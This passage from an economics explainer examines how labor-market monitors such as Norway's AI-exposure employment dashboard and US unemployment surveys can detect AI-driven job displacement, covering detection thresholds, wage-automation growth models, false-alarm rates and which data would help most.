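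Norway can avoid the problem of unrepresentative firms because every employer reports its employees and their pay to the government each month. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, use these records to run a public dashboard, kiindeksen.no, that shows employment by occupation, age and AI exposure. Its main figure compares employment growth since October 2022 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for private-sector workers aged 21 to 60, and averages the latest three months. With data to February 2026, employment had grown 0.1% in the most exposed fifth and 0.3% in the least exposed, a gap of −0.2 percentage points.

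The dashboard uses counts of workers in each occupation and age group because these are available quickly. Such counts can mislead if, for example, firms with many exposed jobs are shrinking for other reasons. Hernæs and Kostøl therefore checked them against individual records. They began with the dashboard's counts, repeated the calculation with individual records, limited it to firms with at least 20 workers, and then compared exposure groups within the same firm and month. The table shows the change in employment in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed, in log points, averaged over the period since October 2022.

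| Age | Dashboard counts | Individual records | Firms with 20 or more workers | Within the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 31–40 | +7.8 | +7.5 | +8.4 | +5.0 |
| 41–50 | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| 51–60 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 |

The results are similar at every step, so the quick counts are a reasonable substitute for the slower within-firm comparison. This agreement supports only the measurement. In both versions, the exposed and less exposed groups were already diverging before ChatGPT, in every age group. If something other than AI caused that earlier divergence, the two methods would agree and both would be wrong about AI.

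The choice of age group affects the result more than the choice of method. When Hernæs and Kostøl copied the design of the American payroll study, with full-time workers aged 22 to 25 in a fixed set of firms, a gap opened in spring 2025 and reached about 35 log points, or 30%, by February 2026. The gap opened at about the time Anthropic released Claude Code, which Deming considers a better starting date than the release of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence because the groups had already diverged earlier, but a monitor should detect sudden changes of this kind, and the main index did not.

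The main index could hardly have detected a fall in employment confined to young workers. Its standard error is about two points, so it has to move about four points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If 22- to 25-year-olds were a tenth of the workers in the most exposed fifth, a 30% fall in their employment would lower the index by only three points. The index drifted from +1.7 in the January 2025 data to −0.2 in the February 2026 data, which Hernæs and Kostøl treat as noise. They advise watching for a sustained move larger than chance would explain.

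### How large a change has to be

Surveys of unemployment have a similar limit, which is easy to calculate. If a survey covers n people before an event and n different people afterwards, and the unemployment rate is p, the smallest change that stands out from chance is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If two surveys each cover 1,500 people and unemployment is 6%, the measured rates must differ by at least 1.7 percentage points (1.96 standard errors) to count as a statistically significant change. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only 5% of comparisons. A true rise of exactly 1.7 points would pass this test only about half the time. The true rise would have to be about 2.4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

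Fairlie and Wu chose summer 2026 because they thought it might be the first in which AI was common enough at work to affect new graduates. They put the unemployment rate for recent graduates at 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in summer 2022 and 7.8% in summer 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). If they had 1,500 people each summer, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing 2026 with the average of several earlier summers would lower the threshold for a significant difference, to about 1.3 points with four summers. But the survey interviews the same people for several months in a row, so three months of data include fewer people than responses, which raises the threshold again. A finding of no significant rise therefore rules out a jump of several points, but a one-point rise could easily have gone undetected.

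Massenkoff and McCrory, in their March 2026 report for Anthropic, put their detection threshold at about one percentage point. They compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who have no exposure, both much larger groups than one age group of graduates. Their method would detect a scenario in which the most exposed tenth of all workers lost their jobs, raising unemployment in the most exposed quarter from 3% to 43%. It would also detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which that rate doubled to 6%.

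A one-point threshold could miss a large rise in unemployment among young workers. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 7.4% of the exposed quarter, as they do of the whole ADP sample, a 10-point rise in their unemployment rate would add only 0.74 points to the group's rate. Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise in young people's unemployment in exposed jobs, but the rate at which young people started such jobs was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

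Averaging over a long period also delays detection. The one-point threshold applies to the average change since ChatGPT's release, a period of 40 months by March 2026. If a white-collar recession had started then and immediately raised exposed workers' unemployment by three points, the average would have taken another 20 months to reach one point. Estimates for single months would show the rise sooner, but with more noise.

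### Signs of a change across the whole economy

Because of the missing intercept, broad automation could leave the gap between exposed jobs and others almost unchanged. National employment and unemployment levels therefore matter as well as gaps when looking for transformative automation. Suppose AI cuts employment in the most exposed jobs by 12%, while better robots and weaker spending by laid-off office workers cut it in the least exposed jobs by 10%. The average loss is 11%, but the gap is only two points, which is within the noise of Norway's index. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge this limit and would not attribute a parallel rise in unemployment across more and less exposed jobs to AI while AI still leaves many tasks unaffected. According to SIEPR, unemployment in the most exposed occupations has been rising, but no faster than in the least exposed. Ahn and Carollo, however, found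 a faster rise in the most exposed occupations with a different exposure measure.

The first warning sign would be pay and employment falling together for workers of all ages. So far, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds only muted signs of the pattern seen among young workers in those up to 34. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that experienced workers gained jobs in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. If those jobs began to shrink too, the explanation that AI replaces only textbook knowledge would no longer hold.

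Another sign would be that displaced workers can no longer move to other occupations. With β = 1 and Fan's δ of 4.8 for cognitive occupations, a 10% fall in demand lowers employment by 8.3% and pay by 1.7%. If people can only accept less pay or stop working, δ might be 0.3, and the same fall lowers employment by 2.3% and pay by 7.7%. Once pay has adjusted, a monitor that tracks only headcount could therefore show an improvement when displaced workers have fewer options.

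Some workers may already find it harder to move to other jobs. Ahn and Carollo found that job-switching fell more among workers with high exposure to AI than among others. The highly exposed workers also changed tasks within the same job more often, so part of the adjustment is happening without a job change. A general hiring slowdown would make switching harder too. The decisive test is whether people who leave shrinking occupations still find comparable pay in growing ones.

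The third sign is unusually fast output growth, which would rule out a recession as the main cause. The neutral readings for output and productivity growth in July 2026 count against transformative automation at that date. They do not rule out losses in a few occupations, because those occupations are too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect national output.

### Why pay may rise first

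Growth models suggest that falling pay could be a late sign of large-scale automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as tasks of different complexity, with machines taking over more complex tasks over time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the work people do.) In the model, automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, then lowers them once it displaces too much labor.

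A small example with invented numbers shows why. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines do, and K the number of machines per worker. A machine and a worker are equally good at any automated task, and the tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, everyone employed, and machines doing all the automated tasks,

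output per worker = 1 / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]

pay = [(1 − Φ) × output per worker]²

With four machines per worker:

| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Pay | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 55% | 3.60 | 2.62 | 73% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

At first, human labor limits output. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and each hour of their work becomes more valuable because everything else has become plentiful. When more than about 55% of tasks are automated, so many people crowd into the remaining ones that their work is no longer scarce. At 80%, a worker earns exactly as much as a machine brings in.

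In this scenario, pay more than doubles before it falls, so rising pay does not prove that workers are safe from automation. Labor's share of income gives an earlier warning because it has already dropped to 73% by the time pay peaks. Between 40% and 55% automation, output per worker grows 44% while pay grows 16%. An economy where productivity steadily grows faster than pay could therefore be on this path even while everyone gets raises. Labor's share has also declined for other reasons, such as higher profit margins, so the speed of the decline is a more useful warning sign than the decline itself.

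Wages do not have to peak and then fall. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the same scenarios, describes a race between automation, which pulls wages down, and the accumulation of machines that complement the remaining human tasks, which pushes them up. With nine machines per worker in the example, pay at 70% automation would be 4.3 instead of 2.0. In one scenario, wages collapse and later recover. Korinek and Suh also show that if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough very complex ones remain, wages rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. Pay rises at first in all of these cases, so nobody can tell them apart using only the early part of the curve.

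In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while automation devalues the work of most others. Average pay could then keep rising long after most people's pay had begun to fall, so monitoring should also track median and low pay.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) examines an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. A person's wage there approaches what the computing power needed to reproduce their work could earn elsewhere, and labor's share of income approaches zero. If the computing power that could replace an hour of bookkeeping would earn $15 in its best other use, a bookkeeper's hourly pay tends toward $15, which could be above or below today's pay. Labor's share can therefore shrink while wages hold steady or rise, because output grows much faster. The cost of having AI do a job, relative to what the job pays, would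 be a useful additional series because it can change before pay does.

### False alarms and late ones

If an indicator is tested every month at the 5% level, noise alone has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of setting off at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the readings are independent. Monthly readings overlap, which lowers this figure. Waiting for three alarming months in a row removes most false alarms but delays the warning by two months.

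Recessions are a bigger source of false alarms than noise. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that large-scale automation has begun, and an indicator detects it 80% of the time. If the indicator gives a false alarm in 5% of other years, an alarm means there is a 64% chance that automation has begun. But if 15% of those other years are recessions, and the indicator gives an alarm in 90% of them, the chance falls to 33%. Distinguishing automation from recession therefore matters more than reducing noise, which is a reason to combine employment data with output data.

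A government should act when the probability of large-scale automation exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the loss from acting needlessly and L is the loss from failing to act in time. If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. Collecting better data and preparing faster unemployment payments are inexpensive and easy to reverse, so C is small and weak evidence is enough. Permanent taxes on AI or large new income programs need stronger evidence. A false alarm can also do damage by itself, for instance if students abandon fields that would have kept hiring them, or if officials ignore the next warning.

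A late warning of falling entry-level demand is harmful because workers who miss a first job also miss the experience that later jobs require. Restoring demand three years later would not give them that lost experience, and firms might by then lack people to promote.

### When displacement looks like a shortage

If employers cut mostly junior staff, average pay rises as employment falls, and sign restrictions classify this as a fall in labor supply. A central bank relying on that result would conclude that workers are scarce and that pay is pushing up prices. It would keep interest rates high, which lowers demand for labor further. A government might respond to the supposed shortage by subsidizing training or recruiting abroad for the same occupation, which would push pay down further.

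Labor cost per unit of output can reveal the mistake. When the firm in the earlier example cut 20 of its 50 juniors, average pay rose 8.3%, but labor cost per unit fell 13% if output did not change, so the higher average pay would not push prices up. If the firm had instead lost workers to a real shortage, raised everyone's pay by 8.3% and produced less in proportion to its staff, labor cost per unit would have risen 8.3%. Industry-wide figures are less clear, but the difference should be in the same direction.

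A central bank could also make the opposite mistake and treat a fall in immigration as automation. If it then cut interest rates to support hiring, employers would compete for too few workers, and prices would rise. Lower rates would be an incomplete remedy even if automation were the cause. They could help displaced workers find jobs elsewhere, but they would also make it cheaper for firms to automate.

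### Data that would help most

Larger surveys would help, but detecting a change of half a percentage point from 6% unemployment would require about 17,000 people in each period instead of 1,500. Even with records covering nearly every employee, Norway's index has a standard error of about two points, because occupations grow at different rates for many reasons other than AI.

The most valuable new data for separating the causes would be payroll or tax records that follow the same people into and out of jobs, education and unemployment, with their occupation and total pay, including bonuses. These would show whether young people missing from exposed jobs found better work, settled for worse or found none. They would also distinguish raises from changes in who is employed. The next most valuable addition would be official vacancy counts by occupation, which are the quickest check on whether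 a shortage is real. The United States publishes these counts only by industry.

Researchers who run the monitors have proposed improvements. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to expand and reweight its payroll sample, and to test exposure measures that account for higher sales when AI lowers prices. It also wants the Transformation Tracker to include productivity gains that standard accounts miss. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the 2023 ratings of what AI can do and following graduates whose degrees are in exposed fields. Hernæs and Kostøl call for better measures of what AI can do and how workers use it, since the same occupation can lose work to AI or gain from it depending on workers' skills.
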